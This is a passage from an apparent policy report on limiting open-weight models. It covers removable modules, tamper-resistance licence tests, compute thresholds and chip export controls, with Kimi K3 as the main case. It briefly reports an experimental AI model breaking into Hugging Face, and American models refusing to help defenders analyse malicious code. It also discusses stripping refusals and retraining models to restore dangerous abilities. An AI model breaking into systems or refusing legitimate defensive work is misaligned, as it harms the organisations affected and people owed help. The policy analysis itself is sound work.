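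Filtering and removable modules may work better in larger models. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, both methods left a wider gap on the removed subject as the models grew, with little loss elsewhere. Kimi K3 is more than 500 times larger than the largest of these. The team measured only how well the models predicted text, and doesn't know whether later training to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation.

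Other researchers are trying similar designs. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* adds removable parts to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In image generation, *Pristine Models* (2026) puts unsafe concepts in a detachable module during pre-training, which suppressed them better than unlearning them afterwards. All these designs appeal commercially because a developer can publish the reduced model and still sell the full one to customers it has vetted, though this also makes the full model worth stealing.

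### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Dangerous biology depends on particular facts, such as which change makes a virus more infectious, and a filter can look for the documents that contain them. Hacking depends much more on skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to follow what the code does, notice where it could go wrong and test the idea, as a programmer does when fixing a bug. A model trained without any manuals on cyberattacks can still be good at most of these steps. To remove that ability, the developer might have to make the model worse at programming, one of the main things customers pay for. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

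Leaving the cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training lowered its score on Moonshot's exploit test by less than 10 percentage points, and the model still scored 48 points above the older K3. This suggests that general training can greatly improve a model's hacking even when the developer tries to avoid it. It is not a clean test of filtering, though, because Moonshot removed the material only from the later training, and K3 may already have learned a good deal about attacks.

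The modular experiment does not settle the matter. Its cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers, and the team checked whether the model had become worse at predicting similar papers. A model could become worse at this and still write working exploits.

A shortage of training data is also less likely to stop someone from restoring a model's hacking skills than its biology skills. Hacking competitions have produced many public exercises, and CAISI built one of its tests from 285 challenges on a university's training site. A computer can often check whether a solution to a hacking exercise works, while checking an answer in biology may require an expert or a laboratory.

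Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face asked American commercial models to help investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model, according to *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026). The American developers could have fixed this by exempting trusted defenders from the refusals, but that would not have helped if their models had never learned to understand an attack.

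### What a licence would have to test

A licence that limited what a downloaded model could do would have to cover the versions users can make from it, so examiners would need to remove the model's trained refusals before measuring its dangerous abilities. In its capability tests, CAISI switched off the separate filters around the American models but did not remove the refusals trained into any of the models.

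Examiners would also have to retrain the model and measure how much ability they could restore. Let C(b) be the highest score they reach on a dangerous task after spending a budget b on computing, data and expert help. The licence could require C(b) to stay below a limit T. An ordinary safety test covers only the model as released, so it doesn't measure how fast C(b) rises. If two models both refuse every dangerous request at release, one might still cross the limit after $50 of retraining while the other stays below it after $50,000.

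The budget b would largely decide how strict the licence was. Half a million tokens, as in the modular experiment, would represent a casual attacker. A state or a well-funded criminal group could use far more than O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million. The regulator would also have to allow for attacks getting cheaper, because the licensed copies would remain in use for years.

Some tests would have to give the model documents, a search tool and the ability to run code. Comparing its results with those of an unfiltered model using the same tools would show whether the missing knowledge still mattered. Comparing them with the results of people who had only a search engine would show how much the model helped.

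Outsiders should carry out at least some of these attacks, because defences have often failed when someone other than the inventor tested them. There is no standard procedure for this yet. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it for harmful purposes before release. That model was gpt-oss, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested in biology and hacking. Even a good test shows only that the examiners failed to restore an ability within their budget, and someone else might succeed with a better method.

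A model cleared for use as a hosted service would need a separate decision before its weights were released, because it would lose the service's filters and account bans. DeepSeek adopted this rule for its own models in December 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

A developer might be able to pass such a test in biology by filtering its training data or removing a module, at least for a modest budget. But nobody has shown a way to remove a model's hacking ability while keeping it first-rate at programming. If a regulator set a low limit for hacking, the most capable developers would probably have to keep their weights private or publish a weaker model.

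## Licences and compute thresholds for training

Regulators can test how well a model resists tampering only once it exists, and by then someone could copy or steal it. A training licence applies earlier, while a developer is still deciding how large a model to build. Most proposals decide which developers need a licence based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this number before training begins.

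### How a training rule would work

A developer estimates the compute needed to train a planned model and compares it with a threshold set in law. The developer can go ahead if the estimate is below the threshold, but otherwise has to report the training run, submit the model for testing or wait for permission, depending on how strict the rule is.

A high compute threshold would exempt almost all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. It proposes letting companies train potentially risky frontier systems only if they accept oversight. Regulators can also check the amount of compute a developer reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and that the data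 centre's operator may be able to confirm the figure.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that an independent tester examine each model above a threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the model's release, much as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft, but the developer would not need permission to train it.

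Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines a far stricter rule, under which states would agree to ban all training above a threshold. To enforce the ban, they would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants to prevent dangerous models from being trained because a finished model may run on only a few chips, and nobody can reliably prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

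### Estimating the compute

A common estimate of a model's training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The 6 comes from the work done on each weight for each token: about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight afterwards.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives both figures for the predecessor of K3. K2 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion per token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

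6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains. Elsewhere, 10²⁶ FLOP has become the usual threshold for closer scrutiny. K2 used about 30 per cent of the lower figure and 3 per cent of the higher one, so neither threshold would have covered it.

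Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 gives neither a token count nor a total for training compute. K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, so training on each trillion tokens takes about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. With the same amount of data as K2, K3 would have needed 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, which it would cross at about 16 trillion tokens. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times K2's data, so K3 most likely falls between the two thresholds. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs by any developer probably exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

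These estimates cover only pre-training. Developers now also use a lot of compute for a later stage, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A regulator who counted only pre-training would get the same figure for K3.1 Pro as for K3.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for a South Korean government programme. Its developers planned to use 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, converted this into a fixed compute budget, and then chose a design to fit it. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the same as for Kimi K2. This kind of planning makes a licence workable because the developer knows the total before training starts, but it also lets the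 developer aim just below the threshold.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, through better network designs, training methods and data. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, a capability that needs C today will need

C × 2^(−t/h)

after t months. With h = 8, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 10²⁵ in 27 months. Any developer with a tenth of the original compute could then build it, and a rule fixed at 10²⁶ would not apply.

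Eight months was a reasonable guess for h in 2024, when Kembery, in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cited an estimate of 8.4 months with a range from 5.3 to 13. Recent estimates of progress are mostly faster, but they vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, or an h of about 3.6 months, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute, and estimates a 60-fold fall each year. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a fall of about 1.6 times a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same.

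| Estimate | Reduction in compute per year | Halving time h | Time for a 10²⁶ capability to need only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 18 months | 59 months |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 12 months | 40 months |
| Worked example above | 2.8 times | 8 months | 27 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 2.1 months | 7 months |
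| MIRI | 60 times | 2 months | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out better data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for much of the improvement. MIRI's figure describes the compute needed to reach a level that someone else has already reached, which is closer to the position of most open-weight developers. The data are also thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but calls the method quite unreliable. A legislator who writes a threshold of 10²⁶ into law therefore can't tell whether it will go out of date in one year or five.

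The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with the transformer design, which nearly all current models use, and with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder level, which took larger runs. Most of the smaller improvements they tested saved the same proportion of compute at every size, but together these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

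If this pattern holds, large developers have gained most from new methods, and a developer kept below a threshold would gain less than the formula predicts. But Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³. The European threshold is a hundred times higher than that, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale. Limits on compute might also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

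AI systems that do AI research could keep shortening h. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For this to happen, AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough, and each chip has to yield more and more research on those tasks. The second condition is harder to meet, and holds if efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of effort, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. A ban on larger training runs might then fail to stop progress even if everyone obeyed it. However, the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, which such a ban would restrict.

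### Why efficiency also helps the leaders

Falling training costs don't by themselves let small developers overtake large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. For example, an image-recognition model that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leader, can train a better model for the same money.

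Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and that the requirement falls tenfold each year. A leading company can use 10²⁶ FLOP, a smaller company 10²⁵ and a university 10²⁴. The leader can build the capability now, the smaller company in a year and the university in two. By then, the leader's 10²⁶ FLOP will achieve what would take 10²⁸ today. Leaders also use more compute each year, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute grows about fivefold annually, which would widen the gap further.

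Pilz and colleagues conclude that new dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in models from the companies that spend the most. A licence covering only those companies could therefore give a government early warning and time to prepare before smaller developers catch up, which takes a year in the example. That time is less useful if attack is easier than defence. For instance, a leading company's excellent protein model might still not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. Leading companies can also lose their advantage once models do a task almost perfectly, because further improvement hardly matters.

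The sequence depends on the leader keeping the weights private. If the leader publishes them, the university can download the finished model instead of waiting two years for training to get cheaper. A training licence with no condition on release would therefore do little to delay open-weight models when the leader wants to publish.

Efficiency gains also seem too slow to explain how Kimi K3.1 Pro could be only about three months behind closed models. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a little under half in three months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a year to match the leader's current models through efficiency gains alone. A developer only three months behind must have more compute than that, better methods than average, or help from the leader's outputs.

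### What training compute misses

Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone who starts from downloaded weights can therefore produce a dangerous version without coming near a compute threshold. Fine-tuning even the largest open models no longer requires great engineering skill. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, adapted its systems so that customers can fine-tune all of K3's weights. A regulator could add the original developer's compute to the customer's, but then anyone who made a trivial change to a very large model would need a licence. Counting only the new compute would exempt nearly everyone who fine-tunes such a model.

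Distillation allows a similar saving. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities for 3 per cent of its training compute. A training rule that stopped the original would also stop its copies, since they can't be made without it, but the rule doesn't cover copies made once the original is available.

A user can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question or by choosing the best of many answers. *Beyond Training* reports that no existing threshold rule imposes a duty on this heavier use of inference. This gap may matter less for the most demanding tasks, because Barnett expects that very heavy inference might need clusters large enough for a government to monitor.

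Even among new models, more training compute doesn't always mean more capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later training of a smaller model. Specialised models can need far less compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the protein program AlphaFold took only 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold, yet similar tools could one day help someone design a biological weapon.

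### Three ways to repair the rule

A government could lower the threshold as training gets more efficient. The European Commission can already change its figure without a full vote in Parliament, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that this doesn't settle how experts should choose the new one. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold every year. At that rate, to keep covering a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after about eighteen months. Projects the size of Kimi K2 and A.X K2 would then need licences.

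Barnett warns that the approach would fail altogether if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A gaming chip doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. By the formula, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall to that level in about four and a half years at Epoch AI's rate, or ten years with h = 8. Both estimates are probably too short, because small training runs seem to benefit less from new methods.

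Some supporters of compute thresholds want them to rise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, for example, predicts that the threshold will increase over time so that the rule keeps applying only to a few frontier systems. A rising threshold makes sense if the aim is to spot new dangers where they first appear. But to keep a known danger out of open-weight models, the threshold has to fall, and the rule has to cover more and more developers.

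Testing what the model can do would address the problem more directly. A hacking test measures a model's hacking ability regardless of how much compute went into it. Critics such as Hooker, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, regard fixed thresholds as "shortsighted" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. But full testing can't happen until the model exists, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects that no set of tests can cover every danger. The *California Report* recommends that governments that use compute at all use it as a low-cost first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. Amodei's proposal does this. Such a filter still misses a dangerous model that took little compute, unless the regulator sets the threshold low and gives most of the models it covers only a quick test.

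A rule could instead apply to companies above a certain size, measured by revenue or spending on AI. More efficient training wouldn't weaken it, and a large company couldn't escape it by keeping each training run just under a compute limit. But it would burden large companies that train harmless models and exempt a small company that fine-tuned K3 for hacking. The *California Report* considers general thresholds based on the developer undesirable for now. A size test might work better as an addition to a compute threshold, to stop large developers from avoiding the threshold.

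### What a national licence cannot reach

An American licence for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would mostly bind companies that already keep their best weights private. Even if it had applied to Moonshot, K2 and probably K3 would have been exempt. Any effect on the best open-weight models would therefore come mainly from foreign developers having weaker American models to learn from.

A lower threshold would cover more models, but only those from developers within the country's jurisdiction. Barnett argues that a country that slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting limits would require states to inspect one another. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

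Most of the world's AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres, which would make inspectors' work easier. They would lose some of this advantage if developers learned to train one model across many small clusters. States could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might avoid detection. More efficient training would also make the search harder. If a dangerous capability came to need only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to look for clusters of about 500 chips, such as the one planned for A.X K2, rather than tens of thousands.

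## Export controls on chips and remote computing

A government that cannot license a foreign developer may still be able to limit how much computing power that developer can get. If the developer can't get enough chips to train a model, there will be no model to publish, copy or fine-tune. This is the main counterargument to the claim that controls only determine who publishes a model. AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike model weights, which anyone can copy once they are published. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's.

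A chip shortage in China would also slow Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot at the same time, so one of them would be less likely to publish a model that another could not make. It wouldn't slow Amazon or Mistral, though, so controls aimed at China cannot reduce the capabilities of the best open-weight model below those of the best one developed elsewhere.

Some companies that generally accept open models want tighter chip controls. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan in which Anthropic supported open models where the risks are limited, but also wanted stricter chip export controls, action against large-scale copying of models, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells closed models that compete with Chinese open ones. CEPA, a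 transatlantic policy think tank, regards computing power as the deciding factor now that Chinese and American models are close to parity.

### From the factory to the training run

The United States can regulate chips made in Taiwan because their makers rely on American technology. Its rules treat an advanced processor as a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. This makes it hard for a Chinese company to get a foreign factory to produce an AI chip it has designed.

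The next control applies when someone ships a finished chip. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the government reaffirmed in a May 2026 memo that companies may not sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese firms. It does license some other sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the conditions as of February. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users, and sellers had to identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access.

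Those conditions are difficult to enforce. Someone can move chips after they enter China, a shell company can hide the real buyer, and many Chinese organisations do both civilian and military work. The 50% limit is also generous. If American customers bought two million chips of a given type, China could lawfully receive up to one million.

Once the chips are in a data centre, the operator can rent them to customers anywhere. A developer in Beijing can send its training data and program to servers in Malaysia, run them there for several weeks and download the finished weights, all without any chip entering China. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the policy institute IAPS, explains that American law restricts selling advanced chips to China but doesn't clearly cover renting out the same computing power. The bill it discusses would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals.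 IAPS wants the Senate to widen the bill's definition of cloud infrastructure.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department has tried to restrict access to rented computing by controlling the chips that data centres need. Its new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

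Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The threshold is therefore equal to

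12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200 chips

If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 333 chips would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about ten years to reach 10²⁶. Training Kimi K3 probably took an amount between these two figures. A Chinese company could therefore train a small model in a data centre below the threshold, but would struggle to train a successor to K3 there.

The rule counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they share work and data over a network. A developer that tried to avoid the limit by training one large model across several small rented data centres would normally have to link them, so they would count together. It could still use unlinked sites for experiments or to generate training data. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how the government adds sites together. The comment period runs until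 19 January 2027.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what an online shop shows a customer. Recommenders can run on the same chips as language models, so a data centre operator would have to know what its customer was doing. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

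Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue to serve those companies without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat matters less to operators content with their existing equipment than to those that want to buy more Nvidia chips, although the government claims the rule also covers later changes in how someone uses the chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about earlier arrangements open to legal challenge.

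The new rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and restricted exports of some model weights. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

### Smuggled chips and legal gaps

Chinese companies have obtained a large number of restricted chips despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman work at SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells data on the chip industry. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is around 750,000 chips.

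A small part of that supply would be enough to train one large model. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 100 days on about 1,200 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ would take 100 days on about 12,000. Many of the chips are probably older and slower than this, and dozens of companies share them. Developers also need chips for failed experiments, later training and serving customers. Even so, if the estimate is roughly right, smuggling has supplied enough chips to support several developers of K3's size.

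The public evidence for the estimate comes partly from trade statistics. By value, China records importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. This gap does not prove smuggling, because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it is shipped first. The category includes servers that anyone may sell to China, and one that passed through Malaysia on the way would appear in China's figure but not in Taiwan's.

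Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. They estimate the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion in 2026. But average prices from customs data can't show which chips the servers contained or whether the seller had a licence. The 1.5-gigawatt figure also rests partly on private data.

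Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company may build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. A sale within the United States isn't an export, so the new rule doesn't close this gap. They believe that re-exports from the United States are China's largest source of restricted chips, and the extra licences for Southeast Asia would not stop these re-exports.

The rule has already disrupted some of the Southeast Asian chip trade. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four countries in the region, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not ship existing orders, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If these reports are right, the rule has made the chips harder to get. But it has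 not been in force long enough to affect a finished model.

### What Huawei can replace

Chinese developers can also use chips made in China, mainly by Huawei. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

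Stout argues that China could make up for weaker chips with its more abundant electricity. Stout accepts that Chinese chips may still be a generation behind but thinks the gap is narrowing. If a Chinese chip did half as much work as an American one, a developer could use twice as many, as long as the power was available. But Huawei would also have to make twice as many chips, and Epoch AI found that it makes far fewer than Nvidia, so at the moment China's surplus of electricity can't make up for its shortage of chips.

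DeepSeek's experience shows that Huawei's chips can do some inference, which means running a trained model for users. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) that, according to DeepSeek, Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. Training is harder to move to new hardware, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and one that fails can hold up the rest. But using Huawei chips for inference still helps DeepSeek train models, because it frees Nvidia chips for that work.

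### How long a shortage delays a model

A developer with fewer chips can eventually match a rival's current model, because training methods improve and its own supply of chips may grow. The lag depends on how quickly both happen. Suppose that a developer always has a share s of the leader's computing power, that the leader's computing power grows by a factor g each year, and that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor e each year. The developer will then reach each level of capability later than the leader by

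lag in years = log(1/s) ÷ log(g × e)

If the share is Horinger's 7 per cent (s = 0.07), the lag is about eight months. This uses Bengio and colleagues' estimate of growth in training compute (g = 5) and Epoch AI's best guess for the gain from better methods (e = 10). The lag stays the same as long as the weaker developer's computing power also grows fivefold each year. That developer is always behind, but nothing limits what it can eventually build.

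If controls froze the weaker developer's supply while the leader's kept growing, the lag would grow by log(g) ÷ log(g × e) years for each year of the freeze, or about five months with the same figures. After two years, the weaker developer would be about 18 months behind. Its models would still improve, because it could get more out of the chips it had.

| Yearly improvement from better methods (e) | Lag with 7 per cent of the leader's computing power | Extra lag for each year of a complete freeze |
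|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 50 times | 6 months | 3 months |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The 7 per cent compares two sites, not two countries, and Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips at home and abroad. The formula assumes that both sides benefit equally from better methods, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that larger training runs gain more. If discovering new methods takes a lot of computing power, a frozen supply would also reduce e for the weaker developer, and the lag would grow faster. A ceiling would be permanent only if methods stopped improving, or if no method could produce some capability on the available chips.

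Reports about Chinese developers also describe a delay. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors.

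Less frequent releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the leaders as before. For example, if closed models improve steadily and a developer releases a model every six months, each three months behind at release, the lag grows to nine months before the next release and averages six. With yearly releases, it grows to fifteen months and averages nine. Other Chinese developers might release models in between, but a rule that cuts off overseas computing would probably slow them too.

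### Speed bumps and the search for substitutes

Stout calls the chip restrictions "expensive speed bumps" because they cost American suppliers sales and encourage Chinese firms to replace those suppliers. He cites a rise in Chinese chip stocks on hopes for Huawei's processors, and surveys in which Chinese companies report moving away from Nvidia. He is most worried that companies around the world will adopt Chinese chips and the software written for them. DeepSeek has made adoption somewhat easier by publishing the code it uses to run models on Huawei's hardware.

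Stout also cites a study by Ernest Liu, Yingyi Liu, Alexey Makarin and Xuan Wen of the "China Rule", a 2007 American export rule. They found that the rule reduced Chinese imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but that the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. An export control can therefore strengthen a foreign industry that later makes the control ineffective.

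The study supports Stout's claim about incentives better than his claim that the controls achieve little. Research spending and patents are evidence that firms were trying to find substitutes, but they don't measure how good the substitutes were or how long they took. Advanced chips are also unusually hard to replace, because making them requires specialised machines, materials and memory from a small number of suppliers. The United States restricts exports of chipmaking equipment too. According to Just Security, these controls can still impose meaningful costs and delays, although export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Wessner (2026) reaches a similar view in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* and recommends combining narrower restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

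Another objection is that scarcity makes developers more efficient. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong open model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It attributes this to better use of memory and to synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates.

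This shows that a developer can do more with limited hardware than the officials who wrote the controls may have expected. Hardware may still matter, because DeepSeek might have used the same methods to train a stronger model with more chips. American companies can also copy the methods when Chinese developers publish them. A shortage of chips would help Chinese developers catch up only if it led to improvements that American companies couldn't use or didn't need.

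The controls may also have made Chinese companies more willing to release their weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, says China's open-weight strategy is partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls" (quoted in Stout). This may be because a company without enough chips to serve millions of customers can still win users by letting others run its models. If so, chip controls have made the best open-weight models weaker than they would have been but encouraged companies to publish more of them.

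### What Kimi K3 does and does not prove

Moonshot released K3 almost four years after the United States began restricting advanced chips. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place K3 within one generation of the leading American models. The controls, as enforced up to July 2026, therefore did not keep a Chinese developer from publishing a model close to the best closed ones.

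The White House alleges that Moonshot bought Blackwell servers and used others in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026), so Kimi K3 doesn't show that the company could have built the model without restricted chips. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Moonshot evaded Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. If the allegation is true, K3 is evidence of weak enforcement and of how much Moonshot wanted the chips. If it is false, K3 is much stronger evidence that a developer can come close to the leaders with hardware it is allowed to have.

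Moonshot's plans suggest that chips still limit what it can build. The company is looking for more Blackwell chips to train its next model, which would be significantly larger than K3, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). A developer that could get the same results through efficiency alone would have little reason to take the legal risk.

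Nobody can know how good K3 would have been, or how much earlier it would have come out, if Moonshot could have bought any chips it wanted. The February deadline for existing data-centre services may provide better evidence. If Chinese developers then release models less often while developers elsewhere continue as before, the remote-access rule will be one likely cause. But American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown came from the shortage of chips.

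### Which chokepoints remain after publication

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute, thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after the models are published. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), he argues that the controls then work only at chokepoints, where a government can still block something that users or developers need.

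Once a model's weights are published, American export rules generally don't restrict them. Restricting access to a closed model can also affect more people than intended. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models. The company could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Controlling hardware is more promising, but the November rule would do little to stop anyone from running a model that is already public. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for K3. If these were B200s, their combined TPP would be 2.3 million, about a fifth of the threshold, so a Chinese company could rent enough overseas computing power to run five copies of K3 without triggering the rule. It could also fine-tune a model while staying below the threshold, since 333 B200s could complete a run of 10²³ FLOP, or 1 per cent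 of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, in less than four days.

A lower threshold would cover more of these uses, but also many ordinary businesses. It still wouldn't affect a criminal in a country where anyone can buy or rent Nvidia chips, or someone running a small model on a laptop. Chip controls are much better suited to limiting the next large training run. A developer that has published K3 still needs thousands of chips for several months to train a much stronger successor, and it must get them from a factory, an exporter or a data centre that a government may be able to regulate.

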